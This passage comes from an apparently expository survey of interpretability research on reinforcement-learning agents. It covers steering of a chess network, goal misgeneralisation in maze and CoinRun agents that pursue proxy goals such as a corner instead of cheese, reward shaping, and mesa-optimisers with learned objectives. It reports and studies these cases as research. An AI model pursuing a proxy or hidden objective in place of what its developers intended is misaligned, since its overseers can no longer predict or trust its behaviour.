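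For each property, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that would most increase the network's preference for it. They averaged this direction over ordinary game positions rather than fitting it to puzzles, and added or subtracted it at all 64 squares. The best setting, at layer 13, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting.

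This steering raised the network's success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it normally failed, and failed 129 that it normally solved, only about 1.5% of its usual successes. However, puzzles are a favourable test because bold moves are so often right in them. In ordinary positions, paying less attention to the opponent's threats could do more harm.

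### Is the safety prior a cause or a label?

The steering results are good evidence that something related to caution keeps the network from playing many correct moves. The researchers randomly split the puzzles in half 200 times, each time choosing the property, layer and steering strength on one half and testing them on the other. The chosen property was related to safety every time. Steering in random directions helped much less.

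The steering might work just by making captures and checks more probable, without affecting caution. Sandmann and colleagues examined this by measuring how well each property distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves. Properties that did this better were also somewhat more effective for steering, with correlations of about 0.4. But three of the four safety-related properties worked better than expected from this relationship, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better.

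Another result is harder to fit with the idea of an override. The steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Together with the other published figures, this implies that roughly 240 of the 519 newly solved puzzles had never been forgotten, because no layer had ranked the correct move first. In these puzzles, the steering may have helped a second-ranked move that look-ahead already supported, or it may have made bold moves more probable in general. Recovering a forgotten puzzle by steering is therefore weak evidence about why the network forgot it.

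Steering at layer 2, an early layer, gives some support to the override account. Steering there towards moves that expose the opponent's king worked nearly as well as the best setting at layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer. This suggests that the steering mainly weakened whatever happens in the last layer, rather than strengthening the earlier solution.

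"Safety prior" therefore seems to be a useful label for a pattern of mistakes. Steering shows that researchers can influence the cause of this pattern, but it doesn't yet identify that cause. Sandmann and colleagues say they have no precise account of how the network implements the prior, and Stockfish's properties are only substitutes for whatever Leela represents. Many separate rules about pins, exposed kings and undefended pieces could produce the same tendency.

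Lin and colleagues explain one case more specifically. BT4 could give checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn on h7 with its queen, but it gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They traced the checkmate's low probability to a feature that detects the player's own pawns. Switching this feature off on g2 alone raised the probability to 90.6%, and removing the pawn there from the board raised it to 91.7%.

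They propose that the pawn on g2 makes the queen look protected and the position look secure, so the network puts too little weight on the immediate win. Removing the pawn feature weakened a later feature connected with exchanging queens by 37%. But suppressing that later feature directly raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points. The experiment shows that the pawn feature matters, but the proposed intermediate steps account for only a small part of its effect. It also covers only one position in a different network, so we can't infer from it how most forgotten puzzles arise.

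### How far the puzzles limit the claims

The puzzles in these studies are far from typical chess. A puzzle already has an unusually clear best move, and Jenner and colleagues kept only about 2.5% of the puzzles they started with. In 83% of those they kept, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The look-ahead results were generally weaker in the remaining puzzles. For head 12 in layer 12, the result reversed, with the other 4,095 entries mattering more than the single look-ahead entry.

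This selection was reasonable for showing that look-ahead exists, but it can't show how often Leela relies on look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Rules of thumb may be enough in a quiet opening position.

The way puzzles are selected also affects how many are forgotten. The filtered set has about three forgotten puzzles for every eight solved, while the published figures imply that only about 4.5% are forgotten in the less selective general set of 10,000. Puzzles also reveal excessive caution much more readily than excessive boldness, because their solutions are nearly always forcing moves. Puzzles would not show a late layer correctly rejecting an unsound sacrifice in an ordinary game. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they did their causal experiments on only one network.

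The location of a mechanism may change even within one network. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. Litman removed each attention head in turn and averaged the heads' depths, weighting each by how much its removal changed a move's score. With the network's weights fixed, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.88 of a layer deeper for knight moves that attack the king and queen together. In the same positions, the average also moved about 0.3 of a layer deeper for the most probable blunder that would leave a piece free to be captured. Maia-3 learned from human games, not from reward, but the result is a reason to recheck a circuit whenever the agent's inputs differ from those on which researchers found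 it.

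## Goals inside a maze-solving agent

Researchers studying Sokoban and chess agents could largely take the agent's aim for granted and study how it chose its moves. The maze-solving mouse's aim is less clear, because it finds its way well but sometimes goes to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues deliberately trained it in a way that made this likely, and Mini and colleagues then looked for its goals in its activations.

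### Training an agent that goes to the wrong place

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn real skills; otherwise it may memorise sequences of moves and get stuck in a new level. There must also be a proxy, something other than the intended goal that correlates with reward during training but not afterwards.

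In the CoinRun experiment, the proxy was the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always lay in training. In the test levels, the coin lay in a random place that the agent could reach. The trained agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin and could only run into it by accident, so it wasn't completely indifferent to the coin.

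Agents went for the coin far more often when its position was random in just 2% of training levels, and more often still when that share was larger. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

The maze agents needed much more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained versions in which the cheese could appear anywhere in a square region at the top right, with widths ranging from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is a little surprising, because in all but the smallest region, the mouse has to find the cheese to earn the reward, not just reach the corner.

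A proxy can also be a step toward the reward. In another game, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

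An agent's apparent preference for one goal may come from how it detects objects. The agent trained to reach a yellow line, described earlier, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They concluded that the agents detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent that relied on the green channel would detect the yellow gem but barely detect the red line.

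To call a failure goal misgeneralisation, researchers also need to show that the agent is still pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path: either the agent is heading for a particular square, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule for reacting to the kind of square directly ahead. They tried the test on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led to the goal's old position, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, which makes the first about 8 million times as probable if both start out equally likely. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device explanation.

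The test gave the right answers for these paths, but a program had generated them to fit each category. The researchers accept that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The test also uses only behaviour, so it can't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to the goal.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. They ran it in 10,000 mazes with the cheese anywhere, and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. In each maze, the routes to the two separate at a *decision square*.

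The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it does not simply go to the top-right corner. A logistic regression on three distances predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distances were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was greater.

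Most of the improvement comes from the first feature. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without it, but only to 81.7% or 81.9% when either of the others was left out.

Mini and colleagues were particularly interested in the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The network sees the whole maze at once, and its discounted reward depends only on the number of steps, so how close the cheese looks shouldn't affect an ideal agent's choices. They infer that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because straight-line distance is closely related to the number of steps. When they repeated the regression on 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes, straight-line distance had no effect or the opposite effect in four of them, while the other two features had the expected effect in all 13. They left out the networks trained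 with the two smallest regions because those networks didn't pursue distant cheese at all.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers began their search inside the network by running it on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square both times. They called the difference in activations the *cheese vector*. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations at every step made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. At the starting square, the subtraction trivially reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese, so the result is interesting only because the method also worked elsewhere in the maze.

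Mini and colleagues explain in their first write-up that Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, then looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticed channel 55. Setting the whole channel to zero slightly weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese and had no other apparent effect. By moving the cheese around and watching the activations, the team found 11 channels out of 128 whose activations follow the cheese's position. The network therefore represents the cheese separately from the corner, even though training kept the two close together.

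If these channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's move. The researchers tested this with resampling ablation in 200 mazes. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the replacement activations came from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the decision mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese. The 40% is hard to judge by itself, because even moving the real cheese wouldn't change the best move every time.

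A second measurement supports the hypothesis less strongly. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The 0.88% is 70% of the figure for cheese in a random place, but it should be close to zero if the cheese-tracking channels carried only the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they expected. They suspect that the channels they picked have an unusually strong effect on behaviour, which would raise both figures. The average also covers many squares where the cheese has little effect on the next move, so it could hide large changes at a few junctions. The random channels are a useful control because the cheese's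 position made almost no difference for them.

### Redirecting the mouse

To measure how well the edit to channel 55 redirects the mouse, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the t moves along the direct route from the start to the target, and the score is their geometric mean. If the mouse makes each correct move with probability 0.9, the score is 0.9 whether the route has 5 steps or 50. Multiplying the probabilities alone would give distant squares lower scores even if the mouse were equally reliable at each step.

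On 13-by-13 mazes, editing only channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores are not success rates, because a score can be high even when the mouse usually takes the wrong turn at the junction that matters. Much of a maze consists of corridors with one obvious way forward, and the mouse's moves there raise the score. For example, if the mouse makes the right move with a probability of 0.95 at 19 steps of a 20-step route but 0.01 at one junction, it will follow the route less than 0.4% of the time, yet the score is 0.76.

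The edits work best near the route that the mouse tends to take without them. With the seven most effective channels edited, the average score was about 0.9 for squares on the path to the top-right corner and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from that path. The edits still raised the score at every distance compared with the unedited network. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, guessed that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time, but he had not measured this.

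Moving the cheese to the target square gave higher scores than any of the edits. If the 11 channels carried everything the network uses to find cheese, editing them should have worked about as well as moving the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. The edits may also have scored lower partly because one large value in each channel only roughly copies the pattern that real cheese produces.

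### Predictions made in advance

Turner published *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* under the name TurnTrout shortly before the results came out in March 2023. In it, Turner described how the network had learned and asked readers to put probabilities on what the team would find. "Shard theory" is the idea that agents learn a collection of influences on their decisions, each active in particular situations, rather than one fixed objective.

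Five readers gave probabilities that the team could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01% of the activations. Their estimates were 1%, 10%, 15%, 35% and 40%. They probably underestimated how much such a small edit could do, since the edit to channel 55 changes only one of the layer's 32,768 activations, or about 0.003%. But it isn't clear that the team met the full criterion, because the edit works only for some destinations and the team measured path probabilities instead of the share of mazes in which the edit succeeded.

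Readers also assigned probabilities to three descriptions of the network: it has a single objective that it plans for, it has several goals that different situations activate, or it is something weirder. Of the four who gave figures, three gave the single objective 10% or less, and the fourth gave it 80%. Only one reader thought several goals was the most likely description, which is the conclusion Mini and colleagues reached.

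However, the researchers reached that verdict themselves, and the questionnaire didn't define the options precisely enough for an outsider to check it. A related question was whether the team would conclude that the network combined a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part. One reader answered "conclude what you want" instead of giving a number.

Predictions about behaviour were easier to check. One reader gave a 90% probability that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese closer to the top-right corner, 73% for cheese fewer steps from the decision square, and 70% for cheese closer to that square in a straight line. The regression supported all three predictions, although the straight-line effect varied between networks. Turner had also expected that effect before the project began.

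The exercise would have been more informative if the results had answered every question. Turner said after publication that they didn't, and that some questions were included to keep readers from working out what the team had found. Turner had also neglected to write down a prediction before trying the edit to channel 55.

### A goal, or the location of the cheese?

A reader of the first write-up asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation to get cheese, and not just as its belief about where the cheese is. Someone on the project's side replied that motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation. They used "motivation" to mean whatever part of the network draws the mouse towards a place that changes with the cheese's position. By that definition, channel 55 is part of the motivation. The reader agreed that changing a belief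 can redirect an agent, but doubted that this would give reliable control over a smarter agent with more complicated plans.

The retargeting experiment can't show whether the edited activations encode the mouse's goal or only the cheese's location, because editing them would redirect the mouse in either case. Moving a pin on a driver's map changes where the driver goes without changing what the driver wants. To find a goal in a stronger sense, researchers would need to change whether the mouse pursues the cheese without changing the network's record of where the cheese is.

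Several results suggest that channel 55 is mainly such a record. The mouse sometimes ignores the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so other parts of the network must affect whether it acts on the information. Adding the cheese vector, which should strengthen a desire for cheese, did not change the probability that the mouse headed for it. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, as expected if the vector mostly encodes the cheese's position.

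*Exploring shard-like behavior*, a 2024 follow-up, reports that in mazes without walls, probes on most layers of the same network could detect perfectly whether there was any cheese, wherever the mouse was. In the layer that Mini and colleagues studied, a single activation was enough. Yet the cheese changed the mouse's preferred direction only when the mouse was near it, which suggests that the choice to pursue the cheese depends on later layers.

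In the same study, the cheese had its largest effect on activations in a fully connected layer near the output. The effect was strongest when the mouse was next to the cheese and had largely faded when the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. But the layer also feeds the value head, so the change may partly reflect a higher estimate of future reward.

A short project from 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, looked at the last convolutional layer and found many channels that seem to mean "go up", "go right", "go down" or "go left". These channels point towards the cheese when it is in its training region, but often point towards the corner when it is elsewhere. The post describes the decision as a sum of competing pushes. If the pushes add 3 to the logit for the cheese route and 2 to the logit for the corner route, and no other action matters, the mouse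 takes the cheese route 73% of the time. These channels are more directly connected to the mouse's choice than channel 55 is, but the project doesn't explain what makes them switch from the cheese to the corner.

The evidence for a corner goal is weaker than the evidence for a representation of the cheese. Mini and colleagues made a *top-right vector* by changing a maze so that its path reached further into the top-right corner, then subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the changed one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to do so. The vector might therefore represent an open path in that corner, rather than how strongly the corner attracts the mouse.

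When there is nothing else to pursue, the mouse doesn't always head for the corner, and in some mazes it settles well short of the corner. *Exploring shard-like behavior* found that in a maze with neither walls nor cheese, the mouse was clearly drawn towards the corner only near the edges and other corners, and had no consistent direction in the middle. An empty maze is very unlike the training mazes, so this result may not apply to ordinary ones.

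Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether the mouse had merely learned to prefer going up. In a maze where it had to go left to get closer to the corner, it gave left a probability of 96%. In another maze, they put the mouse at the top right and the cheese at the bottom left. The mouse gave the move towards the cheese a probability of less than 10%, which counts against the idea that it heads for the corner only as a step towards the cheese. Each of these results comes from a single maze.

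### An agent with several targets

Few studies seem to have extended this work to other agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the maze task with a simpler layout and the cheese in the top-left corner, but used it to study training methods. A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, is a closer follow-up.

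The agent in the thesis plays Heist, a maze game in which it opens locks to reach a gem. It collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. The agent has five convolutional layers and trained with PPO for about 800 million steps. The researcher tested it in a cross-shaped maze without locks, where it could go straight to the gem or any of the three keys. It still went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

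The maze agent had channels reserved for particular targets, but in this agent the same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. Sparse autoencoders trained on two of the layers didn't separate the objects either. The researcher then added the same constant to every activation in a late convolutional layer. Adding 4.8 made the agent choose the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way through the maze.

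Activations were strongly negative at the places the agent still had to visit and rose towards zero once it had collected the object there. Setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross made the agent go to the fourth arm in every test. Zeroing just 13 of the layer's 32 channels in an arm was enough to keep the agent out of it, whichever object was there.

These edits look more like a change of goal than the edit to channel 55 does, because they change which of several visible objects the agent pursues. But the thesis suggests that adding a constant works by imitating a later stage of the game, when fewer objects remain. The agent may then still be collecting objects in its usual order, but with a mistaken record of how far it has got. Setting activations to zero is similarly ambiguous, because a key disappears from the maze when the agent collects it, and activations near zero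 may mean only that nothing is left to collect there.

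## Why a known mechanism can leave the motive open

In the maze experiments, it was often unclear whether an edit had changed what the agent pursues or only its record of where things are. A fuller account of the mechanism would settle some of these cases but may not settle all of them, because very different objectives can lead to exactly the same choices and researchers disagree about what would count as an objective inside a network.

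### Two rewards with the same best policy

Engineers sometimes add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, which is known as reward shaping. Many of these rewards change which policy is best, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which ones don't. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title, gives the example of an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

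Ng, Harada and Russell's solution is to give every state a number Φ, its *potential*, and to add

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

to the reward for each step. Every best policy under the new reward is then also a best policy under the old one, and vice versa. They also proved that any other added reward can lead to a worse policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

A corridor has three squares, A, B and G. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for entering G, which ends the episode. The function Φ equals 5 at B and 0 at A and G. In this table, the value of a move is the return from making that move and then playing optimally.

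| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Value, original | Value, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B to G | 1 | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −4.1 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 | 0.81 | −4.19 |

Going to G is still the best move from B, even though the shaped reward looks designed for a mouse that likes B and dislikes G. This is because shaping lowers the value of every move from B by the same 5 points. The mouse also gains nothing by shuttling between A and B, since the discounted penalty for leaving B cancels the reward for entering it (4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0). If there were no penalty for leaving B, shuttling would have a value of 23.7 from A, compared with 5.4 for going to G, and the mouse would keep shuttling, much like the bicycle.

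If the potential Φ instead equals the original values, 0.9 at A and 1 at B, then both moves towards G have a reward of 0, staying at B has a reward of −0.1, and going back to A has a reward of −0.19. The mouse seems to be seeking a prize under the original reward and avoiding small penalties under this one, but its best moves are the same under both.

These rewards would make the same choices optimal in any other maze too, because the theorem doesn't depend on the layout. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues could tell the cheese and the corner apart as goals by moving the cheese. If a motive matters only because it predicts choices in new situations, a reward and its shaped version may not be different motives.

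### What a value head would add

The two rewards do lead to different value functions. A is worth 0.9 under both, but B is worth 1 under the original reward and −4 under the shaped reward. A researcher could therefore tell from an accurate value head which of the two rewards an agent had trained on.

The value head gives useful information about the training, but it doesn't settle what the agent is pursuing. Suppose two networks have identical policies but were trained on different rewards, and neither uses its value head to choose moves. If the head determined the motive, swapping the heads would exchange the agents' motives without changing anything they do. It makes more sense to treat the head as a record of the training reward, though not always a reliable one, as the CoinRun agent showed.

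The policy and the value head usually share layers, so the policy may rely on features that developed for estimating value. An accurate value estimate alone would not show this, but ablating those features and checking whether the agent's moves change would test it.

Some agents do choose by comparing value estimates, called *Q-values*, one for each action. Even then, the difference between the two rewards cancels out. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ added to its Q-values. Given the same experiences, the two make exactly the same updates, and their Q-values in any state always differ by Φ. This difference identifies the training reward, but it is the same for every action in that state, so it has no effect on the choice under nearly all the usual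 rules for picking an action. In the corridor, the Q-value of going from B to G is 0.19 higher than that of going back to A under both rewards.

Wiewiora's result also means that an odd estimate can arise without an odd reward. If the agent rarely visited a state, its estimate for that state may be left over from the starting values.

Similarly, PPO's one-step temporal-difference error, δ, is −0.19 for the move from B to A under either reward if the value head is accurate, so both rewards push the policy in the same direction. In real training the value head starts out inaccurate, so the two networks could still end up with different weights and perhaps different policies.

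### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Shaping concerns agents that choose well. If an agent may also choose badly, far more objectives fit its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. They then suppose that an observer knows the policy perfectly and ask which combinations could have produced it. At least four fit a mouse that always moves towards G:

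| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the moves with the highest return | 1 for entering G |
| Picks the moves with the lowest return | −1 for entering G |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the mouse actually makes, 0 for any other |
| Always moves towards G, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |

Any reward can fit the agent's behavior, because it can always be paired with a planner that ignores it. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't narrow the choice of reward, since each pair of reward and planner can account for whatever the agent does there.

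Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. Any such program also yields the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But the last two combinations in the table need only a program for the policy and a few extra lines, which makes them about as simple as possible. The perverse planner with the opposite reward adds only two minus signs to the program for the sensible combination.

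They also argue that a sensible description of a human would be much longer than these degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include many such details. This part of the argument is informal, and they call its conclusion a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible description is the shortest.

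An artificial agent in a small maze may have few quirks. "Find the shortest route to G" takes only a few lines, so the sensible description of the agent may be about as short as the degenerate ones. In that case, a preference for simplicity still wouldn't tell us which to believe.

### Does seeing inside break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only the policy, whereas a researcher with full access can look for the planner and the reward. Three different programs could control the mouse in the corridor. The first stores the number 1 for G, predicts the return of each move and picks the move with the highest. The second does the same with −1 but picks the move with the lowest. The third only follows a list of instructions: "at A, go to B; at B, go to G".

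We can tell the list from the two planning programs by editing them. If we reverse the sign of the stored number in either planning program, the mouse stops going to G, but the list contains no number with this effect. Full access can therefore give us grounds to reject a description in which the planner ignores the reward, whereas watching the mouse never could.

The two planning programs have different code, but they make the same moves in every corridor and respond in the same way to equivalent edits. We could describe the −1 as a dislike that the agent acts against or as a liking written with a minus sign. In a neural network, the sign is often arbitrary. The Sokoban agent, for example, represents some planned moves with negative activations. It is natural to say that an agent's goal is whatever its planning tends to bring about, but this is a convention we adopt and can't derive from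 the weights.

That choice doesn't affect predictions of the agent's behavior. It would matter a great deal to someone trying to satisfy the agent's preferences, the problem that interested Armstrong and Mindermann. An assistant that inferred a person's reward with the wrong sign would work against that person.

It is harder to tell whether an unexpected choice reflects a preference or a mistake. When the maze mouse passes distant cheese, it may have failed to detect the cheese, it may prefer the corner, or it may be bad at acting on a preference for the cheese. Probes showed that most layers of the network register the cheese wherever the mouse is, at least in mazes without walls, so the first explanation looks unlikely, but the other two remain possible. The chess network's forgotten puzzles raise the same problem. Leela could be aiming only to win but planning too cautiously, or it could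 be planning well and placing some value on safety for its own sake. The training search favored the winning move, so we know what the network should have learned, but this doesn't settle which description fits what it did learn.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing between such descriptions requires *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as a sensible goal or a roughly rational planner. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about each other's motives. For a trained network, one could reasonably assume that the planner is fairly competent and works the same way in different situations, so that most differences in behaviour come from the agent's objective or its observations.

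Access to the weights can show how well this assumption fits, but can't prove it. Dividing the network into a planner and an objective is useful if researchers can edit one small part and the agent then competently pursues a different goal. But if every new goal requires changes throughout the network, the division exists mainly in our description. There may also be several ways to divide the same network, just as several algorithms matched the small Boolean networks discussed earlier.

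### An objective that guides a search

Researchers looking for such a part need an idea of what it would be like. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) strictly defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. If training produces a network that does this, the network is a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective is the *mesa-objective*.

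"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which an observer infers from the system's behaviour alone. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, in the trivial sense that it always behaves like a bottle cap. This resembles the reward in the table that the mouse receives for each move it actually makes. But a bottle cap doesn't search for ways to keep water in a bottle, so it has no mesa-objective.

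This account is attractive because a mesa-objective would let researchers predict choices the agent has never had to make. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. If it is an optimiser, a researcher could find the part that scores its plans and test whether that part responds to blue doors or to red objects that aren't doors. The researcher should then be able to predict where the agent will go when it meets both.

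A supporter of this account would look in the weights for representations of several possible plans, a score for each, and a step that selects a plan by its score. Changing the scoring rule should change the agent's choices without making it less competent. This would be easy to check in networks with built-in search, such as TreeQN, which searches a tree of predicted future states as part of estimating the value of each action.

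The definition may still be too narrow to serve as a general account of motives, because a network could steer consistently towards cheese without comparing plans. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but acknowledge that it's unclear whether search is sufficient or necessary.

### Many dispositions instead of one objective

Shard theory, which Turner's questionnaire on the maze agent drew on, explains an agent's behavior by many influences that different situations activate, rather than by a single objective. This fits policy-gradient training, which makes many small adjustments that need not add up to one consistent aim. It also fits the maze agent, a mouse that pursues nearby cheese but often heads for the corner when the cheese is far away.

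If this account is right, the weights contain separate mechanisms that each detect a situation and push the agent towards certain actions. Researchers should be able to weaken one without affecting the others. Setting the maze agent's channel 55 to zero fits this prediction, since it slightly reduced the agent's pursuit of cheese and had no other obvious effect. However, a loss of information about the cheese would produce the same result.

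Choices that vary with the situation do not show that an agent has several dispositions. Suppose a mouse can have either the cheese, worth 10, or the corner, worth 3, and its discount factor is 0.9 per step. It does best to choose the cheese unless the cheese is at least 12 steps further away than the corner, because 10 × 0.9¹² is about 2.8, which is less than 3. The mouse would pursue nearby cheese and ignore distant cheese, even though it has one objective throughout. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used in training, the cheese would have to be about 1,200 steps further away than the corner, far longer than the routes in their mazes. But a trained agent need not discount the future at the rate used in training.

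Stronger evidence would come from a factor that affects the agent's choice but not any outcome it could be pursuing. A stronger attraction to cheese that only looks close would qualify, but Mini and colleagues did not find this effect in all of their networks.

A long enough list of dispositions can fit any policy. An account based on dispositions is informative when it lists only a few and each one predicts behaviour in situations that researchers didn't use to identify it.

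### The goal that best predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a more relaxed standard. On Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. For a proposed goal, they construct policies that pursue it at every possible level of success and are otherwise as random as they can be. For a single decision these have the form

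p(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility)

where β is 0 for random behaviour and grows as the agent becomes better at pursuing the goal. They pick the policy that best predicts the agent and calculate

score = average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of possible actions. The score measures how much better this policy predicts the agent than random guessing does. For several decisions, they add up the scores.

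The example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or its right. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2, or about 0.19, while one that always does scores ln 2, or about 0.69. No system can score above zero for a goal that its actions can't affect.

This approach works for an agent of any design, even one that isn't very competent, and doesn't depend on a guess about how networks store goals. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of a goal-seeking mouse with a "device" is of the same kind. The approach gives researchers nothing particular to look for in the weights, but access to the weights still lets them calculate exact action probabilities in any situation they construct.

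Scores depend heavily on the choice of situations. On the maze agent's training mazes, "reach the cheese" and "reach the top-right corner" would get similar scores because they predict nearly the same moves. Scores also tend to be higher for longer tasks. A mouse that makes 20 moves with five options each could score up to 20 × ln 5, or about 32, so comparing its score with the one-step mouse's would mean little.

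The earlier ambiguities also affect this measure. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than random. This sensible fix is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. In the corridor, the original and shaped rewards also get equal scores, because the predictions depend only on differences between action values.

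### Would the agent adapt?

A measure based only on what a system does may give it credit for a result it brought about by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

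One example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so 75% of the time the mouse goes the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that is trying to get cheese should choose right, but should switch to left if it learns either that the cheese is now usually on the left or that the ice now usually carries it the wrong way.

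By this definition, most trained reinforcement learning policies are not agents. If someone swapped the maze agent's left and right controls, the network would still assign the same action probabilities to each picture, and the mouse would keep going the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the network and its training process together as the agent, since training in the altered maze would produce a different policy. They see this as an insight into where simple agents get their goal-directedness.

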